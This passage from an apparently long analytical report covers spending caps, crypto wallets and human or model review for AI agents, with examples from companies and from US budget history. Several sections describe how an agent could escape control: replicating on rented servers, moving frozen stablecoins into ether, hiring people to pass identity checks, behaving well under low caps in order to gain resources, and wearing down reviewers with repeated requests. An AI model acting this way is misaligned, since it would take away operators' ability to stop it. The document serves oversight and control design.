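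Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish automation from autonomy in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A wallet provides automation by letting an agent make payments without human approval. It doesn't make the agent harder to shut down, because someone can still switch off the servers. They add that agents can make automatic payments through ordinary financial systems too.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to independence into four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent covers its own costs, which requires

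E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the total cost of models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. At the third level, it can start copies of itself on new servers faster than others can take them down. At the fourth, it can also change its own methods when conditions change.

Even the second level is hard to reach. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. A week of continuous work at that rate would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. These figures come from two different systems, so they show only how thin the margin could be. In a 2025 test, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects it was given, though models have improved a good deal since.

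In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully independent agent existed yet. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists agents that fund themselves through blockchain revenue among the areas with the least existing work. Both papers treat such agents as a realistic prospect, and falling computing costs make the second level easier to reach.

### Whether agents should have cryptocurrency at all

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates new ways for agents to do harm. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

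They call the first problem *autonomy*. No bank handles the victims' payments, so nobody can halt or reverse them. The contract may also keep attracting victims after the operator has stopped the agent. The second problem is *anonymity*. Addresses carry no names, so investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even tell whether an agent or a person created it.

The third, *automaticity*, is that a contract can pay strangers without either side having to trust the other. An agent could offer a reward for an illegal act, and the contract would pay whoever proved they had done it. The agent could also buy computing time from honest sellers who don't know that their customer is a program. An operator has to count money locked in such contracts toward the agent's cap. If an agent puts $5,000 into a contract that pays out next month, its own addresses hold $5,000 less, but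 that money can still pay for what the agent wanted after the agent has stopped.

Marino and Juels consider the ability to use cryptocurrency a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent could use it to buy the servers it would need to copy itself. They want developers to test agents for this ability before release, even if nobody has given the agent a wallet. Their examples include the Alibaba agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training.

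Marino and Juels also set out some objections to their own view. One is that blockchains are easier to control than their reputation suggests, since investigators can trace public transactions and some companies can freeze coins. Another is that fears about misaligned AI may be exaggerated, and a third is that cryptocurrency fraud was a problem before AI agents. Marino and Juels reply to the third that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may seek money as a step towards other goals. That seems plausible, but the real cases they cite are mostly errors and attacks, and the pyramid scheme is hypothetical.

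Supporters of such agents disagree about how far to go. *The Agent Economy* (2026) envisages agents that bid for computing time and electricity and pay with the cryptocurrency they earn, with no human handling the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) makes a more modest case for blockchain, based on programmable payments, records that others can audit, and accounts with built-in rules. It says that blockchain does not make agents trustworthy. Allen and colleagues add that these payment systems can work the same way for agents and people and are hard to censor.

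Most of these advantages don't require the agent to have sole control of a key. An agent with a daily allowance in a smart contract can pay strangers automatically and leave a public record. Sole control adds proof that the developer isn't interfering, which matters to people who buy an agent's coins and fear that the developer will steal the money. But a contract can both stop the developer from withdrawing investors' money and limit the agent's spending. Only the vision in *The Agent Economy* conflicts with caps, because a holding limit is meant to prevent an agent from paying for its own growth with its own income.

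### What can still stop an agent with its own key

The companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT are smart contracts, and each issuer can add an address to a blocklist. The contract then blocks any transfer of that company's coins from the address, even one with a valid signature. Allen and colleagues note that both companies freeze coins in response to sanctions requests.

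A freeze works only on addresses that someone has identified. If an agent has 50,000 USDC spread evenly over ten addresses and investigators find seven, Circle can freeze 35,000. The agent could then swap the remaining 15,000 for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Marino and Juels also point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which suggests that freezing has limits.

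An operator generally can't order a freeze and needs a court or public authority to request one. The operator can prepare by letting the agent accept only coins that an issuer can freeze and by keeping a list of every address the agent is known to have used. For ordinary faults, a contract with an owner key is much better, because the operator can act without asking anyone.

Exchanges are a second barrier because they convert cryptocurrency into bank money and many countries require them to identify their customers. An operator can open the exchange account in its own name and permit withdrawals only to its own bank account. But the operator can't stop the agent from looking for an exchange with weaker checks, or from spending stablecoins directly with sellers who accept them. Only public authorities can set rules for all exchanges, and only within their own jurisdictions.

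Identity checks can also fail. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes an agent that hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf. The agent then names one of its own wallets as its human heir, so that it inherits itself when its owner dies. Nobody has documented such a case, but people have long paid strangers to open accounts, and doing so requires no advanced technology.

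Restricting access to computing is probably the most useful barrier for now, because an agent can't run on cryptocurrency alone. At the second of Qu and colleagues' levels, an agent with plenty of money still stops when its hosting company shuts it down. An operator can run the agent on the operator's own machines, block connections to other hosting companies and keep the agent's files where the agent can't copy them. The operator has to do all of this before the agent gets a key.

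The barrier weakens once the agent can rent servers elsewhere. OpenRouter already accepts cryptocurrency for access to models, and some cloud services accept it too. If an agent can start three copies a day, the number of copies keeps growing when hosting companies shut down two a day, but eventually falls to zero when they shut down four. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental. A single company can check its own customers' identities, but only governments can require all sellers to do so.

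Emptying an agent's wallet doesn't stop it permanently. Hu and Fangting describe an agent that runs entirely on decentralised infrastructure and freezes when it can't pay its next bill. Anyone can restart it by sending it money, even decades later. An operator who wants to get rid of such an agent has to delete its program and its key as well as empty its wallet, which may be impossible on infrastructure the operator doesn't control.

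Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't recognise AI software as a legal actor, so claims fall on developers and operators. In 2025, a US federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Singapore's 2026 guidance on AI agents holds organisations legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). An operator who gives an agent sole control of a key may therefore give up the power to stop it while remaining liable for what it does.

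Some proposals would make the agent itself responsible for its debts. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal status under which a court could fine an agent or freeze its money, and the agent would have to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that people could use such an agent to avoid liability, so they would keep the developers and beneficiaries liable too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a legal entity that would group all of one user's agents and spend on the user's behalf. This resembles counting all of an agent's copies as one unit. The A-corp would need new legislation, but an operator can already buy insurance or set money aside for claims.

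Liability is of little use if nobody is left to bear it. Hu and Fangting's main concern is an owner who dies or loses the key while the agent continues to trade. A firm with a contract wallet could have the same problem. If its only owner key is on a former employee's lost laptop, the firm can't lower the agent's allowance or recover the remaining money, and the agent can keep spending its 100 USDC a day until the contract is empty. The firm can prevent this by giving owner keys to three people and requiring any two of them to sign.

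## Fixed caps and caps that change with demand or track record

A cap low enough to stop an agent from accumulating resources may also stop it from doing additional useful work. Suppose the laboratory-supplies firm's purchasing agent normally spends up to $1,600 a day and has a cap of $2,000. If the firm wins new customers and needs $3,000 of stock a day, it will lose sales because the agent can't buy enough. A $10,000 cap would leave room for growth, but it would also let a faulty agent spend five times as much from the first day.

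The operator can keep the cap fixed until somebody changes it, let it follow measured demand, or raise it as the agent builds a record of good conduct. In all three cases, the starting amount can come from recorded runs. A fixed cap is the simplest to enforce, and an agent can't raise it by spending more or by behaving well for a while. But it goes out of date as the work and prices change.

### What companies did in 2026

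Most of the public evidence comes from companies that limited their employees' use of AI tools. Uber encouraged staff to use these tools and ranked teams by how much they used them. It then used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. An employee who used both Cursor and Claude Code could therefore spend $3,000 a month.

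By August, Uber was describing a softer system of spending tiers, used "to avoid imposing strict caps" (Medisetty, 2026, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*). One tier now covers all the tools an employee uses interactively, so using a second tool no longer gives them a second allowance. Agents that run unattended have their own tiers. Employees receive alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher tier. The post doesn't make clear whether the tools stop working at 100%.

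Weekly requests to Uber's agents grew 9.4 times between February and mid-August, while total spending was roughly stable from April. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber's chief technology officer credited efficiency and denied that the company had restricted access. The caps arrived in the same months, so their effect can't be separated from that of efficiency using these figures. With the model held constant, the cost per thousand requests fell 34% from its peak, which *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) dates to April. That would let requests grow about 1.5 times at the same total cost, so any further growth needs another explanation, such as a switch to cheaper models. All these figures are Uber's own.

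Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026 and is considering $100, according to unnamed sources in Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*. Some employees said few people had used the full $300, so the cut may save little. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* calls Apple's limit a hard cap, but Gurman reports that employees can ask senior leaders for an exemption. Tesla's limit is much lower, at $200 a week. Its software engineers had often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week before the limit was set, according to Kay's *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push*. Digiday also describes limits at advertising and marketing agencies, including Roast, PMG and Brainlabs.

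| Organisation | Limit per person | How someone gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A spending tier shared by all interactive tools | A manager approves a higher tier |
| Apple, as reported | $200 a day for some engineers | Senior leaders grant an exemption |
| Tesla | $200 a week | Someone signs off on the extra spending |
| Roast | A set number of tokens | The agency raises the limit at busy times |
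| PMG | $50 a day | The agency may raise it after someone hits it more than once |
| Brainlabs | A spending tier | A department head reviews the work and moves the person up if it is good |

PMG's limit partly follows demand, while Brainlabs makes people earn a higher one. Brainlabs learns more from its method because someone looks at what the money produced, whereas hitting PMG's limit twice shows only that a person wanted more tokens. PMG does talk to the person when this happens, and may suggest a different model instead of a larger budget.

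These limits transfer only partly to agents. Most people stop when they have finished their work, which is why a generous limit cost Apple little. An agent stuck in a loop will use its whole allowance every day, including weekends. At $200 a day, it would spend $6,000 in 30 days, while an employee who used the full amount on each of 21 working days would spend $4,200. The companies were also trying to prevent waste. Employees can't save up used tokens, so the companies' experience offers little evidence about agents that earn money and keep it. It is better evidence of how people behave when they are rewarded for using more.

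### Letting the cap follow demand

Google has used limits that change with demand on a large scale for years. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets processor and memory limits for programs in Google's data centres. The system records what each program uses, calculates a suitable limit from that history, and sends the limit to the machine-management software to enforce.

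*Autopilot* measures success by *slack*, the share of a limit that a program doesn't use. It reports slack of 23% for programs under the system and 46% for those whose limits people set by hand. At those rates, a program that uses 54 gigabytes of memory on average would have a limit of about 70 gigabytes under the system and 100 if set by hand. Despite the tighter limits, the number of programs that suffered badly from running out of memory fell by a factor of ten. Google moved some categories of program automatically and left others for their owners to move, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

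Autopilot is meant to save hardware, so it gives a program the resources it seems to need. An operator worried about an agent accumulating resources also has to judge whether the agent should need them. Memory use could rise because there are more customers or because a bug stops the program from releasing memory, and the usage log may look much the same either way.

Suppose the laboratory-supplies firm resets its purchasing agent's daily cap every month to 1.25 times the highest daily spending of the previous month. With a peak of $1,600, the cap starts at $2,000. When the firm needs $3,000 of stock a day, the agent can spend only $2,000, so the next cap is $2,500 and the one after that is $3,125. The firm loses sales for two months before the cap is high enough. But a faulty agent that always spends its full allowance will also get 25% more each month, reaching about $29,100 a day after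 twelve resets.

The firm could react faster by counting refused requests as demand. This would be worse, because the agent could then raise its cap just by making requests that the firm refuses.

People have inflated their use of AI for much smaller rewards. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees then had agents do unnecessary work to raise their totals. Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several believed that managers looked at it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard covering about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million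 each. The total doesn't show how much of this use was productive.

Roytburg connects this to *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent's spending becomes a target if higher spending brings a higher cap. This can cause trouble even if the agent doesn't understand the rule, because ordinary waste also raises the cap.

A safer method is to base the cap on something the agent can't easily produce. The firm could allow $50 of stock for each customer order its warehouse ships, so the cap would be $2,000 at 40 orders a day and $3,000 at 60. To inflate the cap, the agent would have to invent customers or falsify the warehouse's records. Research agents are harder to cap this way because few outside records show how much research a firm needs. Uber's chief operating officer found it hard to connect the company's growing use of AI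 with more useful features for customers.

### When unused allowance disappears

An allowance that expires can encourage spending even if nobody measures demand. The best evidence comes from the US government, whose agencies generally lose money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week earlier in the year.

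The study covered nearly all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees*. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7% of spending, compared with 1.9% if agencies had spent evenly. To check whether agencies had just put off good purchases, the researchers also examined quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. In the study's 2013 version, Liebman and Mahoney reported that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central rating.

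The 2013 version of *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* explains the year-end spending rush without assuming that officials are careless. Agencies don't know what they will need later, so they hold money back during the year. If no emergency comes, they have to spend the reserve quickly or lose it. One agency could carry over unused money for information technology, and those projects showed neither the year-end rush nor the fall in quality. Using a model of agency spending, the researchers estimated that allowing carry-over everywhere could bring gains of up to 13%.

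The study is about human officials, so it only suggests how agents might behave. An agent has no department to protect, but it could have a similar reason to spend if it is instructed to use all of a budget that expires at midnight. Unlimited carry-over would remove that reason, but it would also let unspent budget accumulate. A unit with a budget of $3,000 a month that spent nothing for a year would be allowed to spend $36,000 at once.

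Partial carry-over is a reasonable compromise. If the unit can carry over at most $1,500, it can never spend more than $4,500 in a month, and it loses less by waiting. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, intermediate rules achieved a large part of the gains from full carry-over. The operator also should not cut next month's cap merely because the unit spent little this month, as that would give the unit another reason to spend.

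### Earning a higher cap

Model providers' usage tiers, such as Anthropic's, set limits based on a customer's record. Customers generally move up as they build a history of paid use. This suits a provider, which mainly needs to know whether a customer will pay. A customer can learn almost nothing about its own agents from its tier, because an agent stuck in a loop improves the record as long as the customer pays the bill. An operator that relies on Anthropic's limit should set a lower one of its own before it reaches the top tier, where the monthly limit rises 200-fold to $200,000.

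An operator can base the record on conduct instead. Suppose the firm raises the purchasing agent's cap by 20% after each month in which checks find no fault. After n clean months, the cap is

cap = starting cap × 1.2ⁿ

Twelve clean months multiply the cap by 8.9, raising it from $2,000 a day to about $17,800. A second clean year would raise it to about $159,000. The firm therefore needs a fixed ceiling, based on the largest loss it can accept. With a ceiling of $5,000, the cap reaches $4,977 after five clean months and stops at $5,000 after the sixth.

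Penalties for bad months are a weak substitute for a ceiling. If the firm raises the cap by 20% after each clean month and halves it after each month with a fault, an agent that misbehaves one month in every five still sees its cap grow by about 4% over those five months, because 1.2⁴ × 0.5 is about 1.04.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. An agent with a 10% chance of a serious fault each month has a 28% chance of going twelve months without one. Among twenty such agents, five or six would probably earn the full increase by luck. By then the possible loss has grown almost ninefold, and the evidence is twelve monthly observations, all made under lower caps than the new one.

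An agent that behaves well with small sums may not behave well with large ones. At $2,000 a day, it may be unable to sign a long server contract or pay for many copies of itself, so its record can't show what it would do if it could. An agent that wants more resources also has a reason to behave well while its cap is low. There is little evidence that today's agents plan this way, but the possibility should be guarded against. Larger increases in the cap should therefore depend on checks of the new things the agent could do with the money, as well as on its record.

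Bhati treats an agent's independence as a privilege limited by budgets for money, risk and people's time, and would update the rules according to results. People's time matters because a larger cap usually gives them more work to check. If an agent spends nine times as much and the firm checks the same number of purchases, more faults will go unnoticed and the agent's track record will look better than it is. The record should start again when the operator replaces the underlying model, since the new one may behave differently.

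### Why a fixed dollar cap still grows

A fixed dollar cap on AI use becomes looser as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year across the tests it examined. At that rate, $100 buys what $5,000 bought a year earlier. MIT FutureTech, a research group, estimated that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so $100 would buy what $500 to $1,000 bought a year earlier.

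If an operator also raises the cap by 20% after each clean month, the two effects multiply. After 12 clean months, the cap is about nine times as large, but the agent can buy about 446 times as much performance at Epoch's rate, or 45 to 89 times as much at MIT FutureTech's. An operator who looks only at the cap would greatly underestimate what the agent can do.

Prices per token have fallen more slowly, partly because much of the gain comes from cheap new models that match older, expensive ones. Rogelberg cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that token costs halved in the year from December 2024, while token use grew by 450%. These figures imply that bills rose to 2.75 times their earlier level. By the end of that year, a fixed dollar cap could therefore have blocked useful work, even though it would have let a faulty agent use twice as many tokens as before.

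Lowering the cap in line with prices would keep the agent's purchasing power steady, but could make the agent useless. At Epoch's rate, a $100 cap would have to fall to $2 within a year. That might pay for last year's level of performance, but not for the better model the firm's work now requires. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, argues that companies still buy the most capable models and pay less for them. An operator could instead review the cap every three months, which would limit the growth in purchasing power between reviews to about 2.7 times at Epoch's rate and 1.5 to 1.8 times at MIT FutureTech's.

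Some of what an agent buys, such as pipettes, doesn't become 50 times cheaper in a year, so the purchasing agent's $2,000 still buys about the same amount of stock. The firm should set a separate, smaller limit on how much of that money the agent can spend on models and servers.

### Limits in other units

An operator can avoid some of the effects of falling prices by capping something other than dollars, but every unit has its own weakness.

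| Unit | What can grow while the cap stays the same |
|---|---|
| Dollars | The amount of AI work that each dollar buys |
| Tokens | The work that a better model does with each token |
| Processor-hours | The calculations that a newer chip does in an hour |
| Calculations | The results that better algorithms get from them |
| Kilowatt-hours | The calculations that an efficient chip does with the same energy |
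| Copies running at once | The ability and speed of each copy |
| Payments | The size of each payment |

Tokens are especially hard to compare. IT Brew notes that a cheaper model may use many more of them if it has to repeat a task until it gets it right. Token use also depends heavily on the method, even with the same model. Uber's engineers had an agent fetch 50 rows from a wide database table in two ways. The query used 1,431,594 tokens when all the data passed through the model, and 900 when the agent ran a short script and received only a summary. A cap that allowed one query by the first method would allow about 1,590 by the second.

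Medisetty breaks Uber's spending into six factors:

total cost = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

This shows why a dollar cap alone permits so much growth. If the price per token falls to a tenth, the product of the other five factors can rise tenfold at the same cost. For agents, users and sessions correspond roughly to copies and tasks, so an operator worried about agents multiplying can cap the number of copies and tasks directly. Uber's tools also compress a conversation when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model could handle a million. This makes each request cheaper but doesn't cap the session's total use, because the session can continue afterwards.

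Another option is to cap the cost of each useful result. Uber tracks measures such as the cost per accepted code change for its managed agents, along with signs of quality such as how often someone has to undo a change. The laboratory-supplies firm could allow its research group $1 for each supplier comparison that a buyer has requested and accepted. The group would still need a starting allowance, because it has to pay for each comparison before the buyer accepts it, and a limit on the number of comparisons, because many small charges can add up to a large total.

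Some limits restrict the kind of resource rather than the amount. Ramp doesn't let its teams use the most capable models for certain tasks that repeat overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing. A rule like this doesn't weaken when tokens get cheaper, but someone has to update it when a model it restricts is no longer among the most capable.

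## Deciding agents' requests for higher limits

An agent that reaches a fixed cap during useful work needs a way to ask for more. Someone then has to decide, often quickly, whether the agent's account is true.

### What a request should contain

Suppose a hospital places a large order with the laboratory-supplies firm. To fill it, the purchasing agent requests permission to spend $3,000 a day for five days instead of its usual $2,000. The request should cover five points, and the reviewer should check each one against a record that the agent can't edit.

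| Point | What the agent writes | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stock for the hospital's order | The order itself, and current stock in the warehouse |
| Amount | $1,000 a day extra, $5,000 in all | Suppliers' quotes and the card issuer's spending record |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. | The delivery date in the contract |
| Results so far | 38 of the last 40 orders shipped on time | The warehouse's shipping log |
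| Cost of refusal | $1,500 in lost profit | The contract's terms on late delivery |

Ordinary software can attach these records to the request, so that the agent doesn't choose which ones the reviewer sees. The reviewer should check the cost of refusal most closely, because the agent may exaggerate it. If the contract lets the firm deliver a $6,500 order a week late at a 5% discount, refusal costs $325. Refusal can also save money. Digiday reports that a cap on staff's tokens at Roast, a marketing agency, stopped some people from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better.

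The firm could let software approve increases of up to $500 if the records match, let a supervisor approve up to $5,000, and require a director and someone from finance to approve anything larger. These thresholds should apply to the total of a unit's increases over 30 days, so that it can't avoid stricter review by splitting a large request into smaller ones.

The enforcement layer should store the increase separately from the normal cap, with its end date, so that the cap returns to $2,000 on Friday evening without anyone having to remember to lower it. An extension needs a new request that reports what the first increase achieved. If nobody answers a request, the cap should stay where it is. The agent shouldn't use a five-day increase to sign a contract that runs for a year.

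### How much time the reviews take

If 2% of 2,000 agents ask for a higher limit each day and each review takes ten minutes, the operator has 40 requests to review. That takes 6.7 hours, nearly a full working day for one person. With 30,000 agents, the operator has 600 requests a day, which take 100 hours and require 17 people reviewing for six hours each.

Ten minutes may be too little. Bhati cites a figure from Google, where a code change's author spends about an hour of active work getting it through review, not counting the reviewers' time.

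The table compares ways to reduce the 100 hours. The shares are assumptions, and each remaining review still takes ten minutes.

| Remedy | Reviews left for people | Hours a day | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Each request covers three times as much | 200 | 33 | A mistaken approval costs three times as much |
| People check a random tenth, and software approves the rest | 60 | 10 | Most bad requests pass |
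| Software refuses half | 300 | 50 | Some useful work stops |
| Group allowances cover 80% | 120 | 20 | One faulty agent can use up its group's allowance |
| A model decides 90% and passes on the rest | 60 | 10 | Nobody sees the model's mistakes |

Reviewing a sample of requests works best when each request is small. If reviewers check a random tenth and recognise every bad request they see, an agent gets nine bad requests approved on average before reviewers catch one. At $200 each, those nine requests total $1,800.

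Automatic refusal is appropriate for requests that lack an end date, exceed the unit's fixed ceiling or repeat one that a reviewer has just refused. Software can't judge whether a request's purpose is sensible, so automatically refusing half of all requests would probably stop a lot of useful work.

A group allowance lets agents draw on a shared reserve without asking anyone. Dept, another marketing agency, caps AI use by team instead of by person. If the 30,000 agents form 300 groups and each group has a daily reserve of $400, the operator has to count $120,000 a day towards its overall cap. Limiting each agent to $200 a day from the reserve stops one faulty agent from using it all.

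These remedies also work together. If software refuses 60 incomplete requests a day and group allowances cover 450 small ones, people have 90 left to decide. They could spend 20 minutes on each and need only 30 hours of staff time a day.

### Whether people refuse

Reviewers who approve nearly everything provide little protection, however many there are. The most relevant evidence comes from Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

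To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automatic reviewer based on a language model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the reviewer allowed.

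Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. The study's results fit that pattern, but boredom or the testers' knowledge that the code wasn't their own could also explain them. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer and published the results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

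If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the bad budget requests they saw, sampling would work much worse. An agent would get an average of about 73 bad requests approved before a reviewer caught one, or about $14,500 at $200 each. Budget reviewers should do better if they have ten minutes and the right records.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. This suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional proposal with several parts than to a stream of yes-or-no questions, which favours fewer and larger requests. It doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan, since many of those who reject one may simply want a different plan.

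Too many questions can also lead people to switch off the review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A manager who receives 40 budget requests a day could do the same by granting every unit a permanent increase.

### Review by another model

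Anthropic's automatic reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each action, then reasons at more length about those it flagged. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second step reduced this to 0.4%. But the second step also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

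An operator could use a model for the quick check and send whatever it flags to a person. If a model reviewing budget requests had the same 8.5% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 51 of 600 justified requests a day, which would take people 8.5 hours to clear. These rates come from programming, so the operator would have to measure its own.

The reviewer sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue its way to approval. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results from its tools, the reviewer did worse on the 52 cases. The test doesn't show whether the agent's arguments persuaded the reviewer or the extra text distracted it. A budget reviewer needs to know the purpose of a request, but it can judge the records before it reads the agent's case for more money.

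In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. Budget approvals should therefore name the supplier, the amount and the end date, so that no reviewer can mistake an earlier approval for permission to spend again.

An agent that can ask repeatedly may eventually get approval. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and the reviewer still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an agent would have a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77% chance in twenty. Repeated requests aren't independent, but limiting them is still sensible. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in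 a row or twenty in a session.

Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. For a budget request, that evidence has to come from records such as the hospital's order and the warehouse's stock count. Bhati also suggests matching the amount of review to the risk. Anthropic still recommends that humans review high-stakes changes to live systems.

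### Units that expect a rescue

If an operator usually approves requests, its agents may also plan differently. The Hungarian economist Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, studied firms in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China that could spend more than they earned because another institution, typically the state, would cover the difference. He called such a firm's budget constraint *soft*, and softer when the firm thinks a rescue is more likely. Firms with soft constraints respond less to prices and become less efficient. Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, added that the problem develops once firms expect to be rescued, and that a single rescue doesn't cause it.

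A reviewer can create this expectation by making a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose the firm's research group has $2,000 and is considering a study that would cost $3,000. The finished study would be worth $2,500, and half a study would be worth nothing, so the group shouldn't start. But if it starts anyway and spends the $2,000, it can truthfully tell the reviewer that another $1,000 will produce something worth $2,500. The reviewer approves, and the firm has paid $3,000 for a $2,500 study. (When a US agency puts Congress in this position, people call it a *coercive deficiency*.)

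The firm can avoid this by requiring an estimate of the full cost before a project starts, and by dividing large projects into stages that are each useful on their own. If the first $1,000 buys a supplier comparison that the firm can use even if the project stops there, the reviewer can refuse the next stage without wasting that money. The firm also has to refuse some requests to fund unfinished work, even when finishing it would be cheaper than writing it off.

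The managers of Kornai's firms remembered earlier rescues. An agent that starts each task without memory can't learn from past approvals, but its instructions may tell it to ask for more when money runs short, which could have the same effect. The employees who design units can also learn that a low initial budget is easy to get approved and to raise later. No one seems to have directly tested whether AI agents plan around expected increases.

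### The US debt limit

The US debt limit is a well-known example of a cap that has always been relaxed. It restricts how much the federal government may borrow to meet obligations Congress has already created. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* states that Congress has acted 78 times since 1960 to raise the limit, extend it temporarily or change its definition, though that count seems to be some years old. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025) counts 104 changes since the end of the Second World War, 22 of them since 2001.

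Congress gives way because refusing would be so damaging. If the government can't borrow, it soon can't pay its bills, and a default could cause a financial crisis. According to *Debt Limit* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the government reached the limit 13 times between 2011 and 2025 without an immediate increase, and each time Congress eventually raised or suspended it. The delays also raised borrowing costs because nervous investors demanded higher interest. GAO estimates the immediate extra costs at $107 million to $161 million for 2011 to 2023.

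While Congress negotiates over the debt limit, the Treasury uses "extraordinary measures", such as suspending investments in a retirement fund for federal employees. These can postpone the crisis by weeks or months. An agent at its cap could similarly delay paying suppliers, so a reviewer should look at unpaid invoices as well as spending.

Congress last raised the US debt limit in July 2025, by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimates that the government could reach it again in February or March 2027, according to the New York Times, as cited in TASS's *US could reach debt limit by February 2027*.

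Defenders of the debt limit can argue that it still forces Congress to make a decision. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Ceiling Q&A* calls the need to raise it a "useful moment for taking stock". Most major deficit-reduction agreements since 1980 came with an increase in the limit. In 1990, for example, Congress passed six temporary increases while it negotiated, then a long-term one together with nearly $500 billion in deficit reduction over five years. The committee acknowledges that the limit prompted only some of these agreements, and that in other cases Congress added an increase to a deal it was already making.

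A forced decision can also lead to more spending. In 2019, Congress suspended the debt limit in a law that the committee expects to add $1.7 trillion to the debt. Andrew Lautz of the Tax Foundation suggests in Hindustan Times' *Tax expert warns US midterms could set up 2027 debt limit standoff* that Democrats could use the next increase to demand the reversal of cuts to health coverage and food assistance.

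The Congressional Research Service notes that small increases in the debt limit may give it more influence over budget decisions but require Congress to act more often, while large increases may make lawmakers feel less constrained. An operator faces the same choice between reviewing requests more often and constraining the agent less. The 1990 negotiations suggest a compromise in which the operator grants just enough for a day or two while the reviewer examines a large request.

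GAO wants Congress to decide on borrowing when it decides on spending and taxes, because by the time the government reaches the debt limit, it already owes the money. A firm can likewise require approval before an agent signs a contract, when refusing would still do little harm. A firm can also refuse more easily than Congress, since it can usually let one agent's task fail without causing a crisis.

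### Signs that review is failing

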